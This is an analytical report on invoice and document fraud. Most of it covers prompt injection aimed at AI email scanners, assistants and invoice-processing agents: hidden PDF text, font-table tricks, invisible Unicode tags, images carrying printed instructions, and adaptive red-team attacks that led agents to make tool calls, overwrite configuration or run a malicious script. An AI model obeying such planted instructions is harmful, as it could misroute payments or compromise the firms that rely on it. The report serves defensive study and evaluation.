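The oldest detection methods look for physical or digital traces of editing. A JPEG file stores a picture in small blocks and discards some detail from each. If someone pastes a digit into a saved picture and saves it again, the pasted area can have a different compression history from the page around it. *Scanned documents forensics* (Gardella, 2025) looks for the color artifacts that a scanner leaves on printed characters, which are missing from characters inserted later. These traces are easily lost, since a messaging service may compress the picture again and a forger can print the edited page and scan it. According to Wu and colleagues, inpainting also leaves no obvious compression seams.

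Software can also look for signs of forgery in fonts and layout by comparing letter shapes, spacing and alignment within a page or against earlier documents from the same issuer. This catches clumsy edits, but not the PDFs in the loan study, which kept the issuers' own fonts.

Metadata is information that a file carries about itself, such as the program that last saved it. Examples include the traces of image-editing software in the VerifTools samples and the earlier versions that Eaton recovered from the false W-9. Ren and colleagues describe a system by Millet and colleagues for medical certificates that combines metadata with the PDF's internal objects, overlays and OCR results. Metadata is more useful as a reason to look again than as proof, because an honest supplier may edit a PDF before sending it, and a forger can take a screenshot, which drops the original file's history.

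Arithmetic and cross-field checks use the extracted values instead of the pixels. Ordinary code can add up line items, recalculate the tax, and compare an account number on one page with the same number on the next. *Generation of Programmatic Rules for Document Forgery Detection Using Large Language Models* (2025) uses language models to write such checks as Python code, then tests first whether the code runs and then whether it catches unseen forgeries. An auditor can read these rules, which is an advantage over a detector that returns only a score.

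Firms can also search for reused images. FinCEN says a reverse image search may match an applicant's portrait to an online gallery of generated faces. Vinogradov found that VerifTools combined a fixed set of templates with a limited number of backgrounds, so a bank with many applications might see the same tabletop behind the passports of supposedly unrelated applicants. An insurer could check whether the same damage photograph appears in several claims. A firm can compare only the cases it can see, including any that other firms share with it.

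### Error rates on known and unknown generators

Zhang and colleagues gave their 935 generated receipts and 300 real ones to five vision-language models. Thirty people also rated how realistic each receipt looked, and the researchers counted a rating of 3 or less out of 5 as "fake". The raters judged only appearance and usually spent about 14 seconds on each image, so their results don't show how well a careful clerk would detect fakes.

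About three quarters of the pictures in this test were fake, a far higher share than any expense department sees. The usefulness of an alarm depends on that share. If a detector catches a fraction r of forgeries and wrongly flags a fraction f of genuine documents, and a fraction p of all documents are forged, then

share of alarms that are correct = r × p / (r × p + f × (1 − p)).

The last column applies this formula to a firm where one receipt in 100 is fake.

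| Detector | Fakes caught | Real receipts flagged | Correct alarms if 1% are fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.2% | 7.0% | 12% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80.7% | 2.3% | 26% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 53.0% | 5.7% | 9% |
| Grok 4 | 99.9% | 90.3% | 1% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 11.4% | 1.7% | 6% |
| People, from ratings | 77.0% | 12.0% | 6% |

Even with the best model in the study, about seven of every eight flagged receipts would be genuine. That is tolerable if flagged receipts get a second look, but not if they are automatically refused. The models date from 2025 and early 2026, and current ones are probably better.

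Small edits to real documents were much harder to detect than whole generated receipts, because one changed number gives a model much less to notice than inconsistencies throughout a receipt. Wu and colleagues measured AUC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen forgery a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen genuine document. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. DocTamper, a detector built for documents, had scored 0.98 on its own test data but scored only 0.563 on the inpainted numbers. TruFor, a general image detector, scored 0.751 on them, and GPT-4o scored 0.509.

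*Beyond Natural Images* (Fu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports a broader test with 27,000 generated documents from 13 generation methods. It compares nine existing detectors with a new one trained on documents. The fake images used to train the new detector all came from a component of one older model, Stable Diffusion 2.1, so its training included none of the generators in the test. The test used equal numbers of real and generated images, so guessing would score 50%.

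| Test | PROBE, the best existing detector on average | Detector trained on documents |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 17 tests | 70.2% | 85.3% |
| Seedream 4.5, edited photographs of documents | 99.2% | 99.5% |
| FLUX.1-Kontext, edited photographs of documents | 50.7% | 93.5% |
| GPT-Image-2, whole documents | 51.2% | 83.9% |
| Nano-Banana-2, whole documents | 63.9% | 60.5% |
| Nano-Banana-2, edited photographs of documents | 50.4% | 60.6% |
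| Nano-Banana-2, edited digital documents | 36.1% | 50.0% |

The averages leave out most of what a buyer needs to know, because the same detector can be nearly perfect against one generator and useless against another, and the firm doesn't know which generator the forger used. The result in the last row is especially worrying for accounts payable, where many invoices are digital files that never passed through a camera. Fu and colleagues also found that the evidence of generation is concentrated around dense text, while many detectors examine the center of the image, which may be blank on a document. Examining the area with the most text instead improved accuracy by 9.6 points without any new training images.

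### Will better generators win?

There is good evidence for the pessimistic argument that detectors learn the flaws of existing generators, and that each new generator has fewer of them. When Wu and colleagues chose tools for their first set of forgeries, they rejected five of seven, including OpenAI's GPT-Image-1, mostly because of wrong or garbled text and poor image quality. A later study used GPT-Image-1's successor, GPT-Image-2, to produce more than 3,000 edited documents, and people correctly identified the fakes only 50.1% of the time, according to ChannelNews' *AI Can Fake Receipts In Seconds But Can't Detect Them, Researchers Warn*. One contributor to *Expenses fraud*, from the British accountants' body ICAEW, had yet to see a convincing AI-generated receipt, though people rarely find out about the fakes that convince them.

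Detectors are improving as well. *Venus-DeFakerOne* (2026) reports 95.77% accuracy on a set of images from GPT-Image-2, the generator that reduced PROBE to guessing on documents. Training data is also getting broader. *Detect Any AI Counterfeited Text Image* (Qu, 2026) presents a collection that includes output from commercial software and mobile apps, and altered photographs of real documents. The evidence supports a delay after each new generator appears, during which a detector may be close to guessing without its owner knowing. It does not show that detection must lose for good. These tests also used forgeries that were fixed in advance, and a criminal who can submit several versions and see which one passes has an easier task.

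The usual reply is that most forgeries, however good they look, fail on facts outside the image. The loan study supports part of this, since the reviewers' only real catches came from numbers that didn't agree. Zhang and colleagues also estimated the effect of a forger correcting the sums, by discounting every detection that rested on arithmetic alone. Claude Sonnet 4's F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines missed fakes and false alarms, fell only from 0.975 to 0.918. Many receipts could still be identified as fake by wrong addresses and items that didn't suit the shop. However, they made no new receipts for this estimate, and a model that has noticed a wrong total may be more likely to find fault with the address.

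Those clues are also inside the documents, where a patient forger can fix them. In the loan study, 31 of the reviewed files had no contradictory numbers, and the reviewers found no evidence of forgery in any of them. The forger can't edit the bank's own record of the account, the clinic's copy of the bill or the chip in a passport. The reply is much stronger for checks against records like these, although nobody knows whether "most" forgeries would fail them, because successful forgeries go uncounted.

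The timing of the check also matters. FinCEN found that institutions often discovered false identity documents only after opening the account, either by reviewing the account-opening papers a second time or by investigating accounts that moved money out as soon as it arrived.

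## Text that software reads and people do not see

A PDF or an email can show a clerk different figures from the ones the software reads, unlike a forged bank statement, which shows both the same false figures. This is possible because both formats store text separately from the instructions for displaying it. If the carton invoice stores a criminal's account number but displays the supplier's correct one, the comparison with the supplier master file raises an exception. An approver who opens the PDF will see the correct number, however, and may well clear the exception on the assumption that the software misread it.

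### How the page and the stored text come apart

A PDF page is largely a list of commands that place numbered codes on the page in a particular font. To display the page, a viewer looks up each code in the font and draws the matching shape. To extract the text, software looks up the same code in a separate table, which gives the letter or digit it stands for. Liu and Ming (2026) point out in *What Users See Is Not What Models Read* that the PDF standard does not require the two results to agree. The separate table has a legitimate use, since it lets people search and copy text even when the font is unusual. HTML emails have a similar split between the text and the styling that controls how it looks. A program that reads the raw message gets the text even if the styling hides it.

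The simplest trick is ordinary text that people can't see, such as white letters on a white page, letters too small to notice, or a line underneath a picture or beyond the edge of the page. PDFs also have a mode that places text without drawing it. Scanning software routinely uses it to lay invisible OCR text over the picture of a page so that people can search it. A firm that rejected every PDF with invisible text would reject a lot of legitimate scans.

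Extraction tools also differ in which hidden text they return. *PhantomLint* (Murray, 2025) found that the common tool pdftotext ignored text in a switched-off layer and text outside the page's outer boundary, while ChatGPT could read both. A firm that screens invoices with one tool and then sends the original files to a model can miss text that the model receives.

PDFs can also contain comments attached to a page, and metadata such as a title or an author's name. They can affect the model only if the software passes them to it. According to SecurityWeek's *The Hidden Instructions That Can Hijack AI Agents*, the security company Bowbridge described an agent that had to find the cheapest of several supplier quotes. One quote's metadata contained an instruction to choose that supplier, and the agent recommended that supplier although its quote was the most expensive. Bowbridge calls this a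 real-world example but does not name the buyer or the model.

Fonts can make the extracted text differ from the visible text without any hidden text. The page can show a 3 while the font's table lists the same code as an 8, so extraction returns an 8. *Invisible Prompts, Visible Threats* (Xiong, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes the reverse approach, altering the font so that one character appears in the shape of another. A search for white or tiny text misses both. A change to the table affects every use of that code in the font, so altering a digit in the account number could also alter the amounts and make the sums disagree. PDF's alternate-text labels, which exist mainly for accessibility, are more precise because each one replaces only the passage it covers. In Liu and Ming's illustration, the page shows "SAFE" but extraction returns "FRAUD".

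Software may also read text in a different order than a person does. A person reads a two-column table across the rows, but the file may store the whole left column first, and some extractors keep that order. On an invoice, this could attach an amount to the wrong label, even though every word is visible and correct.

Finally, Unicode, the standard that gives each character a number, includes characters that most programs don't display. One group, the tag characters, duplicates the ordinary letters, digits and punctuation marks, so a whole sentence written in it can be invisible on screen. A single invisible character can also defeat a fixed rule, such as a duplicate check that compares invoice numbers character by character. If someone puts one inside invoice number 10482, the check will treat the copy as a new invoice, just as it would if the number were 10482-A.

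| Where the false or hidden text is | What reads it | After printing and rescanning |
|---|---|---|
| White, tiny, covered or off-page text | Most text extractors; OCR may also read faint or tiny text | Mostly gone, though small visible print can survive |
| Switched-off layers | Some extractors and model services | Gone |
| Comments and metadata | Software that collects those parts of the file | Metadata gone; comments stay if the print settings include them |
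| Font tables and alternate text | Software that extracts stored characters | Gone, because the scan has only the visible shapes |
| Misleading text order | Extractors that follow the order in the file | Gone, but OCR has to work out the order itself |
| Invisible Unicode characters | Software that reads the characters of an email or file | Gone |

Printing and rescanning a document removes hidden text because the scan contains only what was on the paper. Software can do nearly the same by converting each page to an image and discarding the rest of the file. This adds OCR errors and loses evidence, such as the earlier versions that exposed the false W-9. It also does not remove instructions printed visibly on the page.

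The firm has to make sure that the software discards the stored text. Anthropic's PDF service, for example, does not. Liu and Ming found that in one web chat product, stored text had no effect in short PDFs but did in longer ones, probably because the service switched to text extraction.

Liu and Ming built 25 kinds of mismatch between what people see in a PDF and what software reads from it, and tested them on 16 PDF-processing tools and seven commercial LLM services. Every service was exposed to at least 12 of the 25, and the worst to 21. The planted text was made up of harmless false statements, not instructions, so a model could give wrong answers just by treating the text as true. Exposure depended mainly on the software that prepared the PDF for the model, and the same model could receive different text through a web chat than through a developer interface. A company that tests a few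 tricky invoices in a chat window therefore learns little about its accounts payable software, even if both use the same model.

### Comparing the stored text with the visible page

The obvious defense is to compare a document's stored text with what OCR reads from the displayed page. Murray's detector, PhantomLint, does this to find hidden instructions in PDFs and web pages. It searches the stored text for passages that resemble a list of suspicious phrases, such as a request to ignore earlier instructions. For each match, it runs OCR on an image of the smallest area of the page that should contain the passage. It raises an alarm if words that are in the stored text but missing from the OCR result overlap with the suspicious passage.

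This method doesn't require knowing how someone hid the text. PhantomLint detected the planted instruction in all 26 of Murray's test documents, which used white text, tiny text, covered text, altered fonts and several other techniques. Murray also collected 119 real documents, mostly CVs and academic papers, that contained instructions to a model. PhantomLint found at least part of the instruction in all 113 documents where it was hidden, and correctly did not flag the six where it was visible.

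To measure false alarms, Murray ran the detector on 3,257 papers accepted at a machine-learning conference. It flagged three, or about 0.09%, and all three were mistakes caused by OCR. Two involved non-English letters, and the third had a long passage deliberately set in very small type. OCR can also read almost-white text on a white page that a person would miss, so PhantomLint first blurs low-contrast areas to bring the OCR closer to human eyesight.

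The low false-alarm rate depends on the phrase search, because OCR errors elsewhere on the page don't count. That search is also why PhantomLint would probably miss the altered carton invoice. A criminal's account number is not an instruction and doesn't resemble anything on the list, which Murray wrote with reviewers and recruiters in mind. An accounts payable department would have to compare the extracted fields themselves, especially the account number, and there OCR errors matter much more. A German IBAN has 22 characters. If OCR reads each one correctly with probability 0.999, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error is

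1 − 0.999²² ≈ 0.022.

About one honest invoice in 46 would then raise an alarm. At 99% accuracy per character, it would be one in five.

The IBAN's check digits can remove many of these alarms, because they expose nearly all single-character errors. If the OCR version fails the check and the stored version passes, OCR probably misread the number. If both pass but differ, the file contains two plausible account numbers, and someone should call the supplier on a phone number already on file. A criminal could try to imitate a misreading by making the visible number hard to read, so even when only the stored number passes, staff should not trust it over the master file.

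PhantomLint's comparison checks for missing words, so it can overlook the same words in a different order. It is also slow, averaging 44 seconds per document on a 2021 laptop across 119 real documents, many of them CVs of one or two pages. That is about 82 documents an hour, while Fehlis and colleagues' production system handles thousands. The comparison would add less work for a firm that already runs OCR on every page.

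### Looking for signs of hiding inside the file

Software can also search a PDF's drawing commands for signs of hidden text. Thienpreecha and Subramanian (2026), in *CrackedPDFs*, built a test of this approach. They generated 4,983 one-page documents, including invoices, receipts, memos and forms, and made 29,322 PDFs from them. They planted a hidden instruction in 9,774 of these PDFs, then checked that text extraction returned it and that the visible page did not show it. The other 19,548 were either clean originals or "confounders", harmless variants matched to the injected files so that a detector could not succeed just by recognizing how the test files were made.

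The held-out test set had 973 injected files and 1,946 harmless ones. PromptGuard, a general injection detector given only the extracted text, caught 25% of the injected files. Models given only the drawing commands also did poorly, with a best F1 of 0.651. The best detector used both the text and the drawing commands. It caught 971 of the 973 injected files and wrongly flagged 78 harmless ones, for an F1 of 0.960.

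Thienpreecha and Subramanian don't count a simple text model's perfect score as a success, because the model relied on markers and stock phrases that their own generator put in the injected files, which a real criminal would have no reason to include. They removed the known markers from the combined detector's input. When they retrained that detector with randomly shuffled labels, its performance fell to chance, as it should.

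All 78 false alarms apparently came from confounders, which puts the false-alarm rate at about 8% on confounders and zero on clean originals. On a smaller set of 973 injected files and their 973 matched confounders, the combined detector was right 95.9% of the time. That is 80 errors, which equals the two missed files plus all 78 false alarms. Real invoices pass through accounting programs, scanners and PDF editors, and nobody knows whether they more closely resemble the confounders or the clean originals. If a firm had the average false-alarm rate of 4%, and one invoice in 1,000 contained a hidden instruction, only about one alarm in 41 would be correct.

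The detector also had trouble with hiding methods that were not in its training data. When the instruction was hidden as an acrostic, for example in the first letters of successive lines, the detector gave the injected file a higher suspicion score than its harmless partner only 42% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance. The benchmark includes no scans and no attacker who revises a file until it passes, and Thienpreecha and Subramanian say that it does not show how a detector would perform on real-world PDFs.

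### Hidden text aimed at email scanners

The best-described real cases so far involve emails. Barracuda's *Threat Spotlight* (July 2025) reported malicious prompts hidden in harmless-looking messages. On September 6 of that year, criminals sent an email that claimed to deliver an invoice from Booking.com. SC Media's *Malicious email with prompt injection targets AI-based scanners* describes the security company StrongestLayer's findings. The email contained a hidden block with comments in several languages, probably to confuse language-detection software, and an instruction to an "LLM" to classify the email as benign. It also included a ready-made risk assessment that described the message as a standard invoice notification.

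The criminals used the invoice only as bait to get the recipient to open the attachment, which exploited an old Windows flaw to run malicious code. The hidden text was almost certainly meant to influence a language model, since it was addressed to one and specified the verdict to give.

TechNadu's *Gmail Hidden Prompts Suggest Attackers Attempt AI Prompt Injection* reports that a researcher found text resembling a prompt in a Gmail phishing email, but said it could also be meaningless filler or a false flag. Hidden text can also influence a scanner without giving it instructions, because adding harmless text may make the suspicious part stand out less. Sublime Security's *Prompt injection attacks don't look like what you're seeing in social media* shows a phishing email padded with hidden text from a real newsletter, which the criminal probably chose because spam filters let it through.

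In June 2026, Scholten and Filar wrote in *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection* that almost all the prompt injection Sublime Security was seeing in real attacks was an attempt to get a harmless verdict from a security tool. These criminals were still trying to fool a person, and they used the hidden text to get the email past the filter.

Microsoft's largest case looked at first like large-scale prompt injection. *ASCII smuggling crosses over from AI prompt injection to phishing evasion* (Kochavi and Wolstencroft, 2026) describes a search that the company built to find instructions written in invisible tag characters. The first version kept matching the flag emojis of England, Scotland and Wales, which use those characters legitimately. On February 8, 2026, the improved version matched about 21,000 emails. The next day it matched more than 1.3 million, and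 the daily count peaked at 2.37 million on February 26. Volumes stayed high until May 15, with a pause nearly every weekend.

The sampled emails offered business loans and credit lines and contained no instructions to an AI. The sender had put a single invisible character inside words such as "funding". A person still saw the normal word, but a filter searching for those exact letters might not find it. Microsoft still flagged more than 99% of the messages using methods that didn't rely on detecting the characters, such as checking the sender's reputation. The company recommends removing invisible characters before any filter or model reads an email, and treating them as a warning sign because legitimate emails rarely contain them.

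The count from this search is therefore a poor measure of attempts to control AI. The jump on February 9 came from a new version of an old spammer's trick, but anyone who had seen only the jump could easily have reported more than a million prompt injections in a day.

### Hidden text aimed at assistants and agents

By October 2026, attackers were aiming some hidden text at the AI tools that employees use. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports on a Barracuda analysis of a phishing email that looked like internal correspondence. The email had a password-protected attachment for the employee and a hidden prompt for the AI assistant that summarizes the inbox. If the employee ignored the email, the assistant might still present it as legitimate or urgent.

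Barracuda also described an invoice email with hidden text instructing the assistant to add a fake priority task, a change to a supplier's payment details. This attack doesn't require the assistant to have access to the payment system. The employee reads the task in a summary from the company's own software, which may not show that the sender wrote it. An employee who has learned to distrust emails about new bank accounts may be less wary of the summary. Barracuda presents the case as real, but Mascellino's report gives no victim or amount, and Barracuda did not say how widespread the main campaign was.

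The clearest attempt to use an agent in invoice fraud came later that month. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) reports that on October 22, Sublime Security observed emails with invoices for about $88,000 in the name of a North American cybersecurity company. The sender posed as a founder or chief executive of the target company and usually wrote to its financial controller. The emails included a made-up conversation, much like the ServiceNow ones, and a 10% discount that would soon expire. Sublime Security's *Shut down prompt injection attacks targeting AI email agents and tools* lists the company's own post on the case, "Invoice fraud campaign adds prompt injection aimed at email AI agents", dated October 26, 2026.

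Each email also contained an instruction that the controller could not see. The criminals hid it with the email's styling and also wrote it in invisible tag characters. The instruction was for an email agent to forward the message, with the PDF unchanged, to what looked like an accounts payable address at the same company. The address seems to have differed for each target, which suggests the criminals had done some research.

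Forwarding the email would help the criminal because the invoice would reach accounts payable from the controller's own mailbox. A check of the sender's address would pass, and the clerk might assume that the controller had looked at the invoice. Forwarding also sounds harmless compared with making a payment, and an agent that sorts a controller's mail may do it many times a day. Because the hidden text was in the email and not in the PDF, converting every attached invoice to an image would not protect a firm whose agent read the raw email.

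Trent also reports that Sublime Security tried the message on several models. Some outputs omitted the hidden text, some included it in a summary, and some identified the attack and advised reporting it. The criminals' intention is very clear, though they haven't confirmed it. The tests don't show that the method works, because none of these results involves a model forwarding the email.

### Whether anyone has lost money

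None of these reports identifies a company that paid a false invoice because of hidden text. A researcher quoted in IT Brew's *Threat actors tailor prompt injection tricks not for humans but AI* had seen a few dozen distinct emails with hidden text in a single week, but said of the tactic, "We did not see it work." *Comment les attaques par injection de prompt transmises par email peuvent cibler*, published by the security company Darktrace in May 2026, reported only a handful of documented victims of prompt injection. Nearly all the evidence comes from companies that sell protection against these attacks and therefore have a commercial reason to publish any confirmed loss. The absence of such a report probably means that successes are still rare.

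The absence of known successes is weaker evidence than it looks, because a successful attack would be easy to mistake for ordinary invoice fraud. If an agent had forwarded the $88,000 invoice and a clerk had paid it, the company would have found a convincing invoice, a forged conversation and an email from the controller. It might well have blamed the controller and reported an ordinary business email compromise. To find the real cause, an investigator would need the original email and the agent's activity log, because a printout or screenshot would not contain the hidden text.

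## Instructions printed in the image of a document

Converting a PDF to page images removes its hidden text but keeps every visible line, so a model that can read an invoice can also read an instruction printed at the bottom of it. In tests, models followed such instructions much less often when they came as images than when the same words came as text. This difference shrinks when an attacker can try several versions of the instruction. Firms also lose much of this protection when they run OCR before the model, because OCR converts the printed instruction to text.

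### Two ways to count a successful attack

*Render Before Reading* (Zhang, Baroian and colleagues, 2026) used two tests to measure whether models obey embedded instructions. One of them, DirectInject, gives a model an article, a résumé, an email or a piece of code, and asks for a short summary and the answers to three factual questions. The middle of the document contains an instruction to make an unrelated tool call, such as transferring money or changing a password. Pairing each of four documents with each of 14 such goals gives 56 combinations. An attack counts as successful if the model calls the named tool, even with the wrong details, so a success doesn't necessarily mean that the attacker would have received money.

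In AgentDojo, a benchmark from 2024, an agent carries out a longer task in simulated banking, office, travel or Slack software, and the planted instruction arrives in the output of one of its tools. AgentDojo scores attacks more strictly, because a transfer to any account other than the one the instruction names counts as a failed attack. DirectInject resembles a clerk uploading an invoice and asking about it, while AgentDojo is closer to an agent that fetches invoices from a mailbox on its own.

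### The same words as text and as a picture

Before testing any attacks, Zhang and colleagues gave six models pairs of harmless but contradictory instructions, such as to answer in French and to answer in German, with one as text and the other as an image. The models followed nearly every instruction given alone, in either form. When given both, they followed the text 2 to 300 times as often as the image, depending on the model. The researchers attribute this to companies using almost entirely text to train models to follow instructions, and using images mostly as things to describe or answer questions about.

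They then planted instructions in the two tests, using seven fixed attacks on ten models. For six of the models, the table gives the share of combinations in which at least one of the seven attacks worked.

| Model | DirectInject, text | DirectInject, image | AgentDojo, text | AgentDojo, image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 5.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
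| GPT-5.4 mini | 75.0% | 0.0% | 29.2% | 7.7% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 80.4% | 7.1% | 50.8% | 12.3% |
| Grok 4.3 | 100.0% | 64.3% | 32.3% | 23.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.2% | 55.4% | 83.1% | 41.5% |

Putting the instructions in an image never made an attack more successful, but how much it reduced success varied widely by model. GPT-5.4 mini followed three quarters of the DirectInject instructions as text and none in images, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3 still followed more than half in images. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 resisted nearly all the fixed attacks even as text, so these results can't show how much the image format protects them.

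The gap could also disappear as training changes. The team trained three open models on 12,379 ordinary instructions presented as images, none of which were attacks. Afterwards, the models followed planted instructions in images 13 to 19 percentage points more often. Companies that train models to operate computers from screenshots may be unintentionally causing the same effect, so a firm would have to measure the gap again after every model update.

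### Reading an instruction without following it

A model that doesn't follow a printed instruction may have declined to follow it or failed to read it. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?*, tried to separate these explanations by giving six models 191 English documents with questions about them, each once as text and once as page images. The planted instruction was for one of three operations. "Append" added a marker after the correct answer, "format" put the answer and the marker on one line in a set layout, and "replace" substituted a fixed phrase for the answer. Replacement is the closest to what a criminal wants from invoice extraction, because it puts the sender's words where the correct value should be.

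| Model | Append, text → image | Format, text → image | Replace, text → image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 74% → 5% | 72% → 11% | 99% → 78% |
| GPT-5-nano | 78% → 0% | 72% → 0% | 30% → 1% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2% → 0% | 5% → 0% | 1% → 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 94% → 47% | 98% → 60% | 31% → 0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 65% → 4% | 62% → 2% | 0% → 0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 65% → 1% | 89% → 7% | 4% → 0% |

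Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model that a firm can run on its own machines, looks safe in the first two columns but replaces its answer in 78% of image cases. A firm that tested the model only with an added marker would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the attack that matters most to the firm.

The models could read more of the instructions in images than they carried out. When asked to copy out the planted append and format instructions, Gemini copied more than 90% of them from the images, but when asked the ordinary question, it carried out only 38% of the append instructions and 58% of the format instructions. GPT-5-nano copied just over half and carried out none. When the user's request permitted the operation described in the document without restating it, Gemini carried out every append and format instruction in both forms. An accounts payable prompt that tells a model to follow the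 payment instructions on the invoice could easily grant similar permission, even if it was meant to cover only the due date and bank details.

The most important result for invoice software comes from a smaller experiment, in which Liu and colleagues replaced the page images with OCR transcripts. On 89 documents, Qwen carried out the append and format instructions 71.0% of the time when given the original text, 41.8% when given the OCR transcript, and 1.1% when given the page image. Recognition errors in the transcripts mostly caused the model to reproduce the marker wrongly. Correcting the errors within the instruction raised the share of instructions carried out by only about three percentage points, which could be due to chance.

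Most mature industry systems run OCR first, which turns a printed instruction on a scanned invoice back into text, the form that models follow most readily. The experiment covered only one small model and two of the three operations. The third, replacement, leaves much less room for a difference because Qwen usually carried it out from the image anyway. Still, every other model tested also followed instructions more readily in text than in images. A firm that uses OCR should therefore test for injection with OCR transcripts, because results from the same model reading page images will probably understate the risk.

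### Type size, repetition and an ordinary-looking invoice

Whoever makes a document also chooses how large the instruction is and how often it appears. When Liu and colleagues enlarged the type from size 20 to size 32, Qwen carried out replacement instructions over 25 percentage points more often, and a wider page image with more pixels had a similar effect. Printing the instruction twice raised the success rate of the format attack by 24 points but barely changed that of the append attack. A firm could lower the resolution of incoming pages as a defense, but at the coarsest setting Qwen's score on ordinary questions also fell, from 48.7 to 42.2 out of 100. Lower resolution might well make a digit of an invoice's account number unreadable.

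Masking an instruction inside the model does little to stop the attack when the instruction is printed in an image. Liu and colleagues stopped Qwen from using the part of its input that corresponded to the planted words. This ended the attack completely when the words were supplied as text, but with images the append success rate fell only from 53% to 47%, because the model's vision component had already spread the instruction across the representation of the whole page. Software meant to remove suspicious lines therefore has to edit the scan before the model processes it.

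Zhang and colleagues hired seven experienced red teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses, and several of their successful attacks on payment agents looked like an ordinary bill with the unwanted request added. On one banking task, a short version worked against all four models as text and against three of them as an image. This approach also worked on several tasks against Claude Opus 4.7, which often ignored more elaborate attacks that claimed special authority. These are selected successes and don't give a success rate. The attacks probably worked because a request at the end of a bill looks like part of the job of processing it. An accounts payable department can't treat every invoice as suspicious, so a filter that looks for strange documents or commanding language has little to detect.

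The firm's own instructions can also affect whether an agent resists an attack. Under its default instructions, Claude Haiku 4.5 resisted every AgentDojo attack, partly because it tended to delay financial actions when details were missing. The researchers got a usable test only after telling it that it had enough information and shouldn't ask for clarification. A firm that wants invoices paid without human involvement may give its agent similar instructions.

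### Attackers who can test and revise

In an adaptive attack, the attacker keeps revising the attack against a particular model or defense until it works or the budget runs out. The red teamers spent 144 hours on adaptive attacks, at a cost of about $20,000. They could see each model's replies and tool calls. They submitted 2,894 attacks, of which 386 worked on at least one model as text or as an image. Zhang and colleagues pooled these with the results of two automated attackers and replayed them all against six models on AgentDojo's banking tasks.

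The pooled attacks succeeded less often as images than as text. Their success rate fell from 97.6% of combinations to 9.5% against Claude Haiku 4.5, and from 83.3% to 31.0% against GPT-5.4 mini. It fell only slightly against Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, from 100% to 97.8%. The drops were also small for the two strongest models. Against GPT-5.5, 19.0% of combinations succeeded as text and 16.7% as images, and against Claude Opus 4.7 the figures were 14.3% and 11.9%. Each of these last two drops amounts to one of the 42 combinations the red teamers had attacked.

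Liu and colleagues found that trying even a short list of prepared instructions could recover most of the success an attacker loses by using images instead of text. Qwen's append success was 37 points lower from images than from text with one try per document, but only three points lower with eight. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite followed the same pattern for append and format, while GPT-5-nano showed a clear gap between images and text throughout.

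*Repeat-After-Me* (Chen, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) tested an attack that adds one printed line to a document image. The attack tries to control how the model's answer begins instead of persuading it to take on a different task. Software revised the line in response to the model's output, using up to 1,600 queries per attack. The test used 100 document images, each with an ordinary question from the user, and counted an attack as successful only if the model made the tool call the attacker had chosen, with every detail correct. The attack succeeded in 47% of cases against each of Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and in 85% against Gemini 3.1 Pro. Earlier visual methods reached at most 18% against any of the three.

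These results form a consistent pattern when ordered by how much the attacker could learn from the model. All the figures below are for instructions in images.

| Attack | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven fixed attacks, AgentDojo | 0% | 0% | 41.5% |
| *Repeat-After-Me*, before any revision | 4% | 6% | 32% |
| Human red teamers, AgentDojo banking tasks | 11.9% | 16.7% | not tested |
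| *Repeat-After-Me*, after up to 1,600 queries | 47% | 47% | 85% |

The rows come from different tasks, so the exact differences between them mean little. But the second and fourth rows use the same documents and the same definition of success, and the search raised the success rate about 12-fold for Claude Opus 4.7 and about eightfold for GPT-5.5. The automated attackers in the Zhang study never searched against those two models directly, which probably explains part of the difference between 12% or 17% and 47%. The rest may come from where the image appeared. Chen and colleagues put it in the user's message. They expect their attack to be weaker when a tool supplies the image, as in AgentDojo, because companies train models to give tool results less authority. A firm might therefore be somewhat safer if its software passes scans to the model as tool results instead of as part of the clerk's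 message.

An outsider normally can't send a company 1,600 versions of an invoice and watch how its agent responds, but can practice on the same commercial model or a different one. Images that Chen and colleagues tuned against Claude Opus 4.7 worked unchanged 20% of the time on GPT-5.5 and 39% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. When they moved a successful line to another document with another question, it worked 30% of the time on GPT-5.5 and 56% on Gemini. These rates are lower than those after a full search, but high enough to be useful to someone who sends the same kind of invoice to hundreds of companies.

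An approver who opens the file may see a printed line, which is a disadvantage for the attacker. The attack failed completely on Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 when the line nearly matched the color around it, and small type made it much weaker. Gemini 3.1 Pro was still vulnerable in 77% of cases at the lowest contrast, so for that model a line that a tired approver would probably miss worked almost as well as a clear one. Comparing the PDF's stored text with the visible page wouldn't help, because a scan may have no stored text, and if it has an OCR layer, that text may match the page.

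Invoices often arrive attached to emails, so an attacker can use both text and an image. Chen and colleagues tested this combination on a simulation of OpenClaw, an open-source agent, connected to a chat channel. The agent's instructions warned it about prompt injection. Text alone never made GPT-5.5 overwrite one of the agent's configuration files, even after a long search for a working attack, but it made Gemini 3.1 Pro do so in 32% of cases. Adding an image raised the rates to 90% for GPT-5.5 and 100% for Gemini. They then got a real OpenClaw agent to download and run a malicious script. The agent loads its configuration files each time it starts, so a single message could change its later behavior, much as one false entry in a supplier master file affects every later payment to that supplier.

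### Rendering text as a defense

Zhang and colleagues used the text-image gap to build a defense called Pictionary. It converts all untrusted text, such as the body of an email or the result of a tool call, into an image of black letters on a white background. The user's request and the firm's own instructions stay as text. In accounts payable, this could make sense for emails and for invoices that the software would otherwise read as text. Against three attacks found by automated search, Pictionary reduced the success rate to 3.6% on each of three models, compared with 12.5% to 32.1% for the best of three other defenses. None of the attacks had been adapted to the defense it was tested against.

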